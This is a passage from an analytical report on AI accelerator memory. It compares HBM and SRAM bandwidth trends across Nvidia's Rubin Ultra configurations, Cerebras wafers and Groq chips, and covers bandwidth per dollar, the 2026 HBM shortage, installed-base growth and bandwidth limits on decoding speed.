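That plan came into doubt in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, relaying a story in The Information, describes test versions with 192 or 256 GB, both less than Rubin's capacity. Some use fewer than the sixteen stacks Nvidia had announced, and some use HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, attributes the tests to the worsening HBM shortage and adds that the change could make AI developers reconsider how many processors they need for a large model.

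Doubts about the new memory also seem to have played a part. 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, reports that Nvidia tested at least three versions and was unsure whether 12-die HBM4E stacks would pass technical checks and be produced in sufficient numbers. In September, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move from twelve dies per stack to eight.

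The table applies the capacity formula to each reported configuration, with the B300 as the starting point. It uses an assumed launch date of September 2027 because 권 gives the second half of that year as the planned date.

| Stacks × dies × GB per die | Capacity (GB) | Data wires | Years ahead of earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 × 4 | 1,024 | 32,768 | +1.8 |
| 16 × 12 × 4 | 768 | 32,768 | +0.8 |
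| 16 × 8 × 4 | 512 | 32,768 | −0.6 |
| 8 × 8 × 4 | 256 | 16,384 | −2.9 |
| 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 16,384 | −3.9 |

*Own calculations. The configurations are guesses that match the reported capacities or stack heights.*

To hold 1 TB, sixteen 12-die stacks would need dies of more than 5 GB, which exceeds HBM4's maximum. The 12-die design that 권 and Wang treat as the starting point therefore probably already had less memory than the one Nvidia announced.

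Shorter stacks alone would still leave Rubin Ultra with more memory than Rubin and would not affect its bandwidth. Using eight stacks instead of sixteen would reduce bandwidth too, because it would halve the number of data wires. At Rubin's pin speed, Rubin Ultra would then have no more bandwidth than Rubin.

The August reports all go back to The Information's story, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to 권, Nvidia had not settled the final specification, and a company worried about supply has good reason to test versions it hopes it won't have to sell. Nvidia could also launch Rubin Ultra with short stacks and offer taller ones later, as it did when the B300 followed the B200.

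## Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Nvidia, AMD and Google all store a model's weights in DRAM outside the processor. The companies Groq and Cerebras built chips that hold the weights in SRAM on the processor itself. Groq's chip has 230 MB of SRAM and up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Groq (2022). Cerebras makes a single processor out of most of a silicon wafer, which a factory would normally cut into dozens of chips. Cerebras (2019) listed its first processor at 18 GB of SRAM and 9,000 TB/s. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100, had 0.9 TB/s.

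By the method used for Nvidia's flagships, that wafer is about 35 years ahead of trend, well past AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the bandwidth series omits the V100's own fast on-chip memory, and in independent tests the gain in speed was far smaller than the gain in bandwidth.

### How SRAM reaches such rates

An HBM stack has to send all its data through one or two thousand wires at the processor's edge. SRAM can sit right beside the arithmetic units, so a designer can divide it into many small memories that all work at once. *Cerebras Architecture Deep Dive* (Lie, 2022) describes the company's second wafer, which has 850,000 small cores with 48 KB of SRAM each. In every clock cycle, a core can read 16 bytes from its own memory and write 8. At 1.1 billion cycles a second, that is 26 GB/s per core, so 34 cores match the bandwidth of the V100's main memory. All the cores together reach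 22 PB/s (own calculation), slightly more than the 20 PB/s Cerebras advertises.

The short distances also save energy. Delivering 20 PB/s from HBM4 would take about 12,000 stacks, which would use nearly 500 kilowatts at the 40 watts per stack that Ma and Patterson estimate (own calculation). The whole system around Cerebras's second wafer uses at most 23 kilowatts, according to TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*.

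### What SRAM costs in area

Half the area of each Cerebras core is SRAM, but the third wafer, from 2024, holds only 44 GB. That is about 1.9 MB per square millimetre of SRAM, compared with about 20 MB for an SK Hynix HBM3 die (own calculations). Makers also stack eight or more HBM dies. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) point out in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that the wafer holds little more than one 36 GB stack of HBM3E. A B300 has eight such stacks.

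On-chip memory also leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate that the third wafer has about the same arithmetic speed per unit of area as Nvidia's H100, while Groq's chip has only 11% of the H100's. Their figure for the wafer is too high because it uses Cerebras's advertised speed, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications. Without that assumption, Xie and colleagues put the wafer at 15.6 quadrillion operations a second instead of 125 quadrillion. On ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the wafer then has about 28% of the H100's speed per unit of area, and Groq's chip about 21% (own calculations). Groq's older manufacturing process explains part of its gap with the H100.

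Newer manufacturing processes are unlikely to make SRAM much smaller. The SRAM on Cerebras's chip grew from 18 to 40 GB when the company moved from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process, but only to 44 GB at 5 nanometres. According to Xie and colleagues, SRAM cells do not shrink at all in the most common 3-nanometre process, so Cerebras can add more only by giving up space for arithmetic circuits.

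### Scoring the SRAM chips

The first wafer's 10,000-fold lead over the V100 equals 41 years of bandwidth growth at 25% a year. The V100 had come out a little over two years earlier, so the wafer was 39 years ahead of the trend. At 28% a year, the rate at which the bandwidth of Nvidia's flagships grew from the C870 to the V100, it was 35 years ahead. Groq's chip is about 12 years ahead, even when dated to its October 2022 specification and compared with the H100 (own calculations).

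| Processor | Date | SRAM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Nvidia chip for comparison | Ratio to its bandwidth | Time to read all the SRAM (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, first wafer | Aug 2019 | 18 | 9,000 | V100 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| Cerebras, second wafer | 2021 | 40 | 20,000 | A100 80 GB | 9,800 | 2.0 |
| Groq chip | Oct 2022 | 0.23 | 80 | H100 | 24 | 2.9 |
| Cerebras, third wafer | 2024 | 44 | 21,000 | B200 | 2,600 | 2.1 |
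| Groq 3 | Mar 2026 | 0.5 | 150 | Rubin | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Cerebras, faster third wafer | Aug 2026 | 44 | 43,200 | Rubin | 2,250 | 1.0 |

*Ratios and times are own calculations from the makers' figures.*

Cerebras's bandwidth lead over Nvidia has shrunk since 2019. Its bandwidth barely changed between its second and third wafers, then doubled in August 2026, when the company ran the same design at twice the clock speed, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). From 2019 to 2026, the wafers' bandwidth grew by 25% a year, while that of Nvidia's flagships grew by 42% a year from the V100 to Rubin (own calculations). Moving the model into SRAM therefore brought one very large jump in bandwidth, but bandwidth did not grow faster afterwards.

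### Whether the comparison is fair

Cerebras advertised its first wafer as having 3,000 times the on-chip memory of the leading GPU and 10,000 times the memory bandwidth. The capacity ratio implies a GPU with 6 MB, the size of the V100's shared cache, while the bandwidth ratio implies 0.9 TB/s, the bandwidth of the V100's HBM. Cerebras therefore compared its SRAM with a different V100 memory for each ratio, in both cases the one that made the difference larger.

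The wafer's bandwidth advantage falls to about 2,900 times against the V100's cache, which delivers 3.1 TB/s. The wafer is also 57 times the size of the V100's processor, so a V100-sized piece of it has about 159 TB/s, or 51 times the cache's bandwidth.

The V100 has even faster memory in its registers, which feed the arithmetic units directly. TechSpot lists 5,120 cores running at up to 1.53 billion cycles a second. If each core reads three 4-byte numbers and writes one each cycle, the registers handle about 125 TB/s, nearly as much as the equal-sized piece of wafer.

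| What is compared | Wafer's ratio to the V100 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Whole wafer with the V100's HBM | 10,000 | +35 |
| Equal area of wafer with the V100's HBM | 176 | +19 |
| Equal area of wafer with the V100's shared cache | 51 | +14 |
| Equal area of wafer with the V100's registers | 1.3 | −1 |

*Own calculations. All four scores use the growth rate of the flagships' main-memory bandwidth, so the last two are rough.*

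Memory this fast therefore existed before 2019, but having enough of it to hold a model was new. The V100's registers hold about 20 MB in total, while a piece of the wafer the same size as the V100 holds about 320 MB, and the whole wafer holds 18 GB. A GPU can use its registers' full speed only on data it has already loaded and will reuse.

The right comparison depends on the workload. When a program reuses its data heavily, as in training, the GPU's on-chip memory does the same job as the wafer's and should count. In decoding, the GPU has to fetch nearly all the weights from HBM at every step, so HBM is the right baseline. The fairest comparison is then between equal areas of silicon, because a buyer could use 57 GPUs side by side instead of one wafer. On that basis, the wafer is still 19 years ahead. Including the silicon in the V100's memory stacks would increase that lead.

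### Capacity and price

A Groq chip reads its whole memory in three millionths of a second, but that memory holds very little. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Golden and colleagues find that running it takes between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the maker. Groq must be at the upper end, since 140 GB would fill about 600 of its chips (own calculation). Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras uses four wafers for the same model.

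Larger models need far more wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least 20 wafers to handle inputs of a million tokens. Serving 256 requests at once takes about 40 wafers and costs more than $20 million. The connection out of the third-generation wafer originally carried only 150 GB/s, so Cerebras gives each wafer different layers of the model. Each token has to pass through the wafers in turn, so splitting a model this way doesn't multiply the bandwidth available to one user.

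Bandwidth per gigabyte of memory is not a useful measure here, although it makes the SRAM chips look more extraordinary. The C870 took 20 milliseconds to read its whole memory in 2007 and Rubin takes 15, so the earlier trend is nearly flat. At that rate, any large change would count as many decades or even centuries of progress.

Comparing the hardware by price is more useful. In their May 2026 article, Xie and colleagues treat roughly a million dollars as the price of one wafer system, sixteen Nvidia GPUs or about fifty Groq 3 chips. The GPUs in the table are assumed to be B300s.

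| About $1 million of hardware | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Price per GB held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nvidia B300s | 128 | 4,608 | $220 |
| 1 Cerebras wafer | 21,000 | 44 | $23,000 |
| 50 Groq 3 chips | 7,500 | 25 | $40,000 |

*Totals and prices per GB are own calculations, counting only HBM and SRAM.*

Per dollar, the wafer has 164 times the bandwidth of the GPUs but about a hundredth of the memory. At the growth rate of Nvidia's flagships up to the B200, which came out in the same year as the third wafer, bandwidth would take about 18 years to grow 164-fold. The Groq 3 chips are about 13 years ahead on the same basis (own calculations). Both leads would be longer if bandwidth per dollar has grown more slowly than bandwidth per chip. These chips are therefore still years ahead in bandwidth after adjusting for price, provided the buyer has a model small enough to fit or can afford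 many systems.

### Measured speeds

Golden and colleagues, from Harvard and Meta, tested eight kinds of AI hardware. They had direct access to one Cerebras wafer and a rack of 72 Groq chips, and used the companies' online services when this hardware could not run a model. Their main speed test measured the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with few requests at once. The wafer took 23% as long as the H100, and Groq's service took 30%.

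The wafer was 4.4 times as fast as the H100 with about 6,300 times the bandwidth, and Groq was 3.3 times as fast with 24 times the bandwidth per chip. If decoding speed on GPUs had followed the bandwidth trend, the wafer's speedup would equal nearly six years of growth. The wafer came out two years after the H100, so it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend (own calculations).

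Golden and colleagues also modelled the much larger Llama 3.1 70B with very long inputs. Groq's chips offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use in decoding, but only when the estimates excluded the time the chips spent exchanging data. Cerebras did best with few requests, while GPUs and other HBM chips became competitive as the number of requests grew. Cerebras's wafer used 80% of its full power while idle, compared with 20% for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so it must be kept busy to be efficient.

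Software was another obstacle. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand worked.

The direct speed comparison covers only one small model, and newer systems probably have a larger advantage on bigger models. Cerebras advertises its August 2026 system as up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. Xie and colleagues expect it to produce nearly 4,000 tokens a second for each user of a leading model, while Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reach about 100 in realistic use and 200 in theory. That gain of 20 to 40 times would be roughly 8 to 11 years ahead of trend (own calculation), so even on optimistic figures the speed gain is close to the ten-year line.

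### Nvidia's Groq 3

Nvidia began selling this kind of chip in 2026. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reports that on 24 December 2025 Groq announced it had licensed its technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq kept its cloud business. CNBC had reported the deal as a $20 billion acquisition.

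The resulting Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth, and Nvidia sells it in racks of 256, called Groq 3 LPX. Each rack has 128 GB of SRAM with a combined bandwidth of 40 PB/s, plus 12 TB of ordinary DRAM. The LPX rack works beside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which has about 20,700 GB of HBM4 (own calculation). The Rubin GPUs process the user's input, and then both kinds of chip share the work on every layer during decoding.

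Nvidia announced in August 2026 that Groq 3 LPX was in full production. Nvidia named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt it, and Groq is deploying it with Dell. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Groq 3 LPX produced 3,400 tokens a second running the open model Gemma 4 31B on a 100,000-token input. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that Nvidia's result came from a private system tested before release, while the competing results came from live public services.

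As a single chip, Groq 3 departs less from the trend than its predecessor did. It has 7.8 times Rubin's bandwidth, which puts it a little under seven years ahead of the trend. Comparing whole racks gives a ratio of about 28, or 11 years ahead (own calculations). Nvidia's adoption of the chip therefore brings a jump of roughly the threshold size to the largest maker's product line, far smaller than the factor of thousands that Cerebras advertises.

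SRAM chips are now in serious commercial use, at least for decoding. AMD is pairing its GPU racks with Cerebras wafers in the same division of labour, and Cerebras already runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026) puts Cerebras's order backlog at $25.4 billion, though Xie and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to OpenAI. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue. For now, SRAM works alongside HBM and mainly serves customers who will pay extra for speed.

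Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and that both companies had to add external DRAM to their systems. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras now plans to stack DRAM directly on the wafer in its CS-6 system and use less SRAM, which would free space for arithmetic.

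## Bandwidth per dollar, supply and the installed base

Memory bandwidth per chip has grown at least as smoothly as arithmetic speed. Bandwidth per dollar fits a trend line much worse than FLOP/s per dollar does, but mainly because its trend line is almost flat. In percentage terms, chips have deviated less from the trend in bandwidth per dollar than from the trend in FLOP/s per dollar.

### Scatter around each trend

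The table gives the lines that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted to their 18 top Nvidia GPUs, and how far a typical GPU lies from each.

| Measure | Growth per year | R² | Typical distance from line (factor) | Typical distance from line (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 68.7% | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Bandwidth | 29.6% | 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 37.5%* | 0.93 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
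| Bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 0.49 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

*Own calculation: 1.687 ÷ 1.227. The last two columns are also own calculations.*

If 18 launches are evenly spaced from 2007 to 2025, their dates have a standard deviation of about 5.5 years. The typical distance from the line, in years, is then 5.5 × √((1 − R²) ÷ R²). For bandwidth per dollar, R² is 0.49, so the distance is 5.5 × √(0.51 ÷ 0.49), or 5.6 years. At 5.6% growth a year, bandwidth per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.36 in that time.

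Bandwidth per dollar has an R² of only 0.49 because it has hardly grown, so even modest scatter makes up half of its variation. If it had the same scatter but grew as fast as FLOP/s per dollar, its R² would be 0.97. FLOP/s per dollar, which has larger scatter, would have an R² of only 0.28 if it grew by 5.6% a year (own calculations). The low R² is therefore no evidence that bandwidth per dollar has moved in jumps.

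The distance in years still matters to a forecaster. If someone expects bandwidth per dollar to grow 5.6% a year, a chip that offers 36% more than expected has arrived more than five years early. A chip would need only 1.7 times the trend value to be ten years ahead, whereas for FLOP/s per dollar it would need 24 times (own calculations: 1.056^10 and 1.375^10). AI Impacts' threshold is therefore very easy to reach on a trend this flat, and reaching it would not mean that the change was large.

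Uneven or badly measured prices could account for much of the unevenness in bandwidth per dollar, since launch prices scatter around their trend about as much as bandwidth does. Nvidia doesn't usually publish an official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs and had to approximate the B300's from the price of an eight-processor server.

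The switch to HBM had little visible effect on bandwidth per dollar. Across all the GPUs with known prices, bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8% a year, compared with 4.6% among the GDDR cards alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the trend lines as almost overlapping. GPUs with HBM have much more bandwidth, but their higher prices offset most of that gain.

A nine-year comparison gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold with an Nvidia CPU, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after adjusting for inflation. It has 10.9 times the bandwidth, so a dollar buys about twice as much bandwidth as in 2016. A dollar also buys nearly twenty times as much 16-bit arithmetic (own calculations).

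Arithmetic per dollar has not grown perfectly evenly either. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year since 2023 has a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose from about 0.56 to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, or about 40% a year (own calculation). With less than three years of data, the estimated rate depends noticeably on how the trend is drawn.

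### Arithmetic had a larger step in 2017

The biggest jump in the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's flagships came with the V100, which introduced tensor cores, units that do only matrix arithmetic. In one clock cycle, an ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition, while a first-generation tensor core does 64 of each to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles a second, so it can do about 125 trillion operations a second (own calculation: 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion).

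The P100 could do 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16-bit speed rose 5.9-fold in 13 months, while bandwidth rose 1.23-fold. The next table scores arithmetic speed the same way as bandwidth. Nvidia's chips before the P100 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the figures for those chips are for 32-bit, as in the MIT study.

| Launch | Ratio of 16-bit FLOP/s | Years ahead of earlier trend | Ratio of bandwidth | Years ahead of earlier trend |
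|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 to P100 | 3.0 | +2.7 | 2.54 | +2.1* |
| P100 to V100 | 5.9 | +2.7 | 1.23 | −0.3 |
| V100 to A100 40 GB | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.73 | −0.8 |
| A100 40 GB to H100 | 3.2 | +0.4 | 2.15 | +1.5 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 2.39 | +1.4 |

*Counted from the K40, whose bandwidth the M40 only matched. Ratios and scores are own calculations from Nvidia's peak figures.*

The two largest steps in arithmetic speed came one after the other, and each was slightly further ahead of trend than the P100's step in bandwidth. From the M40 to the V100, 16-bit speed rose about 18-fold in a year and a half, which put it 6.6 years ahead of the trend up to the M40. Bandwidth was only about two years ahead by then, counting from the K40 (own calculations).

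Part of this step comes from the number format. The P100 gained a factor of two by supporting 16-bit numbers, which have half as many digits as 32-bit ones. The tensor-core jump came three years later in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, when the A100's tensor cores gained support for a 32-bit format. By Nvidia's peak figures, 32-bit speed then rose about tenfold, which put it 3.0 years ahead of trend (own calculation). The A100's tensor-core format is less precise than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues count the two together.

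Tensor cores also speed up only matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. AI programs therefore benefited from the step, but only if they could supply the units with data fast enough. A program had to perform 29 operations per byte loaded to reach the P100's peak speed, and 139 to reach the V100's (own calculation for the P100: 21.2 ÷ 0.732). A program limited by memory bandwidth sped up by at most 23%, the increase in bandwidth.

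These steps are evidence against the idea that arithmetic is a smoother input to AI progress than bandwidth. A forecaster who relied on FLOP/s in early 2016 would have been more surprised over the next year and a half than one who relied on bandwidth. Neither quantity came within three years of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

### The price of HBM

The bandwidth a dollar buys has grown slowly partly because memory has become more expensive. Ma and Patterson show that the price of an HBM stack rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte of capacity and per GB/s of bandwidth, or about 16% a year (own calculation). Their data come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 value must have been a forecast.

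Ordinary memory became cheaper over roughly the same years. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, a standard kind of server memory, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per GB/s of bandwidth. Ma and Patterson attribute the rising price of HBM to manufacturing and packaging, which get harder as stacks hold more dies and each die holds more data.

Bandwidth per dollar of a whole GPU can rise while bandwidth per dollar of HBM falls, because memory is only part of what the customer pays for. But memory is a growing part of the cost, according to Epoch AI's estimates of component costs for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by production.

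| Component | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

HBM's share of component costs at the end of 2025 could be 60% to 67% if only the memory price is uncertain, or 54% to 73% if every component's cost is at the extreme that shifts the share most. Under the wider ranges, the 2024 and 2025 shares overlap. Total component costs rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

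### The shortage of 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, TSMC's advanced packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025, and HBM became the constraint during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value that year, and a similar share of the packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Factories could have made many more AI processors, but there was not enough memory to go with them.

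TrendForce traces the wider shortage to the third quarter of 2025. Demand for HBM was on course to more than double that year, and cloud companies were also ordering far more ordinary server memory to run AI models for their customers. The three companies that make most of the world's DRAM gave priority to HBM and high-end server memory, but had little room to expand total production in 2026. HBM worsens the shortage because each gigabyte takes up much more factory capacity than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

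In January 2026 TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices and demand for HBM would each rise by more than 70% over the year. It expected phones and laptops to bear much of the shortage, with cheap phones going back to 4 GB of memory.

Ordinary memory rose in price faster than HBM, the opposite of the pattern Ma and Patterson had found. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, the successor to DDR4. TrendForce expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026. The narrowing gap also pushes up the price of HBM, because memory makers can switch production to DDR5 once it becomes nearly as profitable, and HBM buyers then have to outbid DDR5 buyers. Epoch AI reported that HBM prices spiked in early 2026. Ma and Patterson expect the old pattern to return in the long run, with HBM getting more expensive and ordinary DRAM getting cheaper.

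Higher prices have affected the largest customers. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. Meta raised its spending plan by $10 billion and gave the same reason. These sums cover all kinds of components, not just HBM. The shortage has also led Nvidia to test versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory.

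The effect of higher HBM prices on bandwidth per dollar depends on how much of the increase chipmakers pass on to buyers. If HBM makes up 63% of component costs, a 50% rise in its price raises those costs by about 32%. Nvidia could absorb some of that by accepting a lower profit margin. But bandwidth per dollar grows so slowly that adding 10% to the price of a GPU with unchanged bandwidth cancels almost two years of growth at the long-run rate (own calculations).

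This problem affects Rubin less, because HBM4 provides much more bandwidth per gigabyte. Rubin and the B300 both use eight 36 GB stacks, but each stack provides 2,400 GB/s in Rubin and 1,000 GB/s in the B300. A Rubin stack could therefore cost up to 2.4 times as much as a B300 stack without making bandwidth more expensive (own calculation). HBM4's wider interface gets more bandwidth from the same number of dies, so a generational step in bandwidth is worth more than usual while the shortage limits how many dies memory makers can produce.

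### From chips to the installed base

What AI companies can do depends on all the chips they have, and the newest chip model is at first a tiny fraction of these. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. The total equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s (own calculation).

To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied each chip type's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. Chipmakers rarely publish shipment numbers, so Epoch AI derived them from company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. For chips with several versions, it used the most popular one or an average. Varying these choices gives a total of 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

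The true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges suggest, because they reflect only the choice of versions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges for shipments of individual chips that mostly span a factor of about two. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so some of the apparent growth may come from adding companies that were already selling chips. The total leaves out Groq and Cerebras. It also includes chips that their owners have since retired, but these make little difference because the early volumes were so small.

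Most of the growth must come from selling more chips. Bandwidth per chip has grown by about 30% a year in the long run and by 55% a year from the H100 to the B200. These rates account for between a fifth and a third of 4.1-fold growth on a logarithmic scale (own calculation). The number of chips sold depends on factories, budgets and demand, none of which has to follow the schedule of memory generations.

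Those factors have varied somewhat. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. So the largest recent change in the growth of installed hardware came from a surge in demand.

Installed bandwidth seems to have grown faster than installed arithmetic, although arithmetic has grown faster in individual chips over the long run. One likely reason is that the H200 raised bandwidth without raising arithmetic speed, and the B200 raised both about equally. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The totals for bandwidth and computing capacity come from separate analyses, so the exact difference in growth is uncertain.

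### How the H200 launch became a ramp

Nvidia delivered the first H200 to OpenAI in March 2024, four months after announcing it. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together under their shared design name, Hopper, so Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly the H200 replaced the H100.

| Quarter | H200 share of Hopper shipments | Average bandwidth per Hopper chip (GB/s) | Increase over previous quarter |
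|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 5% | 3,420 | 2%* |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 25% | 3,710 | 8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 55% | 4,150 | 12% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 85% | 4,580 | 10% |

*Compared with selling only H100s. The last two columns are own calculations.*

The H200 launch, a single 43% step in the record of flagships, thus reached customers as a series of increases of 12% or less. The H200 took about a year from its announcement to make up most Hopper shipments.

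The shares are rough because Epoch AI derived them mostly from press reports that described the H200's share in words, such as "limited" for the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI then fitted an S-shaped curve to them, so the curve's smoothness is an assumption. The length of the transition is better supported, because it rests on when mass production began and when the H200 became Nvidia's main product. The delay of Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, gave the H200 a larger role than it might otherwise have had.

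Some transitions are faster. Nvidia announced the B300 in March 2025, and by about the end of that year the chip accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The chips already in use further dilute the effect of a generational step on total bandwidth. Suppose every company switched overnight to chips with 2.4 times the bandwidth, the ratio between Rubin and the B200, and sold as many chips as it would have otherwise. Total bandwidth had been growing 4.1-fold a year, or 42% a quarter. After one quarter, the installed base would be about three months ahead of its trend. The lead would keep growing as older chips became a smaller part of the total, but it could never exceed ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.1 = 0.62 years, or about seven months. If growth had already slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the maximum would be a little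 over eleven months (own calculations).

### Rubin's first shipments

Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026 but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports from a talk by Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by December. Production has increased faster than for any previous Nvidia product, and customers received their first racks only a month after the first one came off the production line.

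With 72 GPUs in each rack, 1,000 racks contain 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4. At 19.2 TB/s per GPU, they add about 1.4 million TB/s of bandwidth a month (own calculation). That is 2% of Epoch AI's total of 70 million TB/s, but the total has since grown. If it was 70 million at the end of 2025 and has grown 2.6-fold a year, as computing capacity recently has, it is now close to 170 million and rising by about 14 million a month. In that case, Rubin provides about a tenth of the new bandwidth. At the older growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, Rubin's share would be about 4% (own calculations).

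Other chips still supply more bandwidth than Rubin. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. If all of these were Ironwoods, they added nearly 2 million TB/s a month, more than Rubin does at its current rate. Customers had received 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. At 8 TB/s each, those GPUs provide about 27 million TB/s. At 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia would need about 20 months to match that with Rubin (own calculations), though it will presumably ship more racks as production grows.

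Only part of the bandwidth Rubin adds comes from the generational step. If Nvidia had put the same number of memory stacks in 72,000 B300s, those chips would have added 0.6 million TB/s a month. The move to HBM4 accounts for the other 0.8 million, or between 3% and 6% of all the bandwidth the world now adds each month (own calculations).

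## How far a bandwidth step raises the speed of AI models

Faster memory speeds up an AI model only if the chip was waiting for data. Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the B200, so a model limited only by memory bandwidth would produce text 2.4 times as fast for a single user. Measured gains are usually smaller than the increase in bandwidth, although a company serving many users sometimes gains more.

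### Arithmetic intensity and the balance point

An H100 has to do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. This threshold, peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, is the chip's balance point. More bandwidth speeds up a program only if its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte, is below the balance point.

The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so its 8-bit balance point is about 590. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) contrasts this with 74 for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for export to China. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more bandwidth (own calculations). It should therefore generate a response for a single user slightly faster than an H100, but take much longer to process a long prompt.

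*FASTGRPO* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) approximates the intensity of decoding as 2B ÷ s, where B is the number of texts the chip is generating at once and s is the number of bytes per weight. The chip reads each weight once for all the texts, then uses it in one multiplication and one addition per text. With one text and one-byte weights, the intensity is 2 operations per byte, or about 0.3% of the H100's balance point.

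Reading a prompt is more like training, since the model processes all of the prompt's tokens together. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip uses each weight 2,000 times per read from memory. That much reuse usually puts both tasks above the balance point.

### One user at a time

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the time needed to read them sets an upper limit on decoding speed:

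tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB. Memory bandwidth limits it to 48 tokens a second on an H100, 69 on an H200, 114 on a B200 and 274 on Rubin (own calculations). These figures don't account for other memory traffic or for whether the model fits in the chip's memory.

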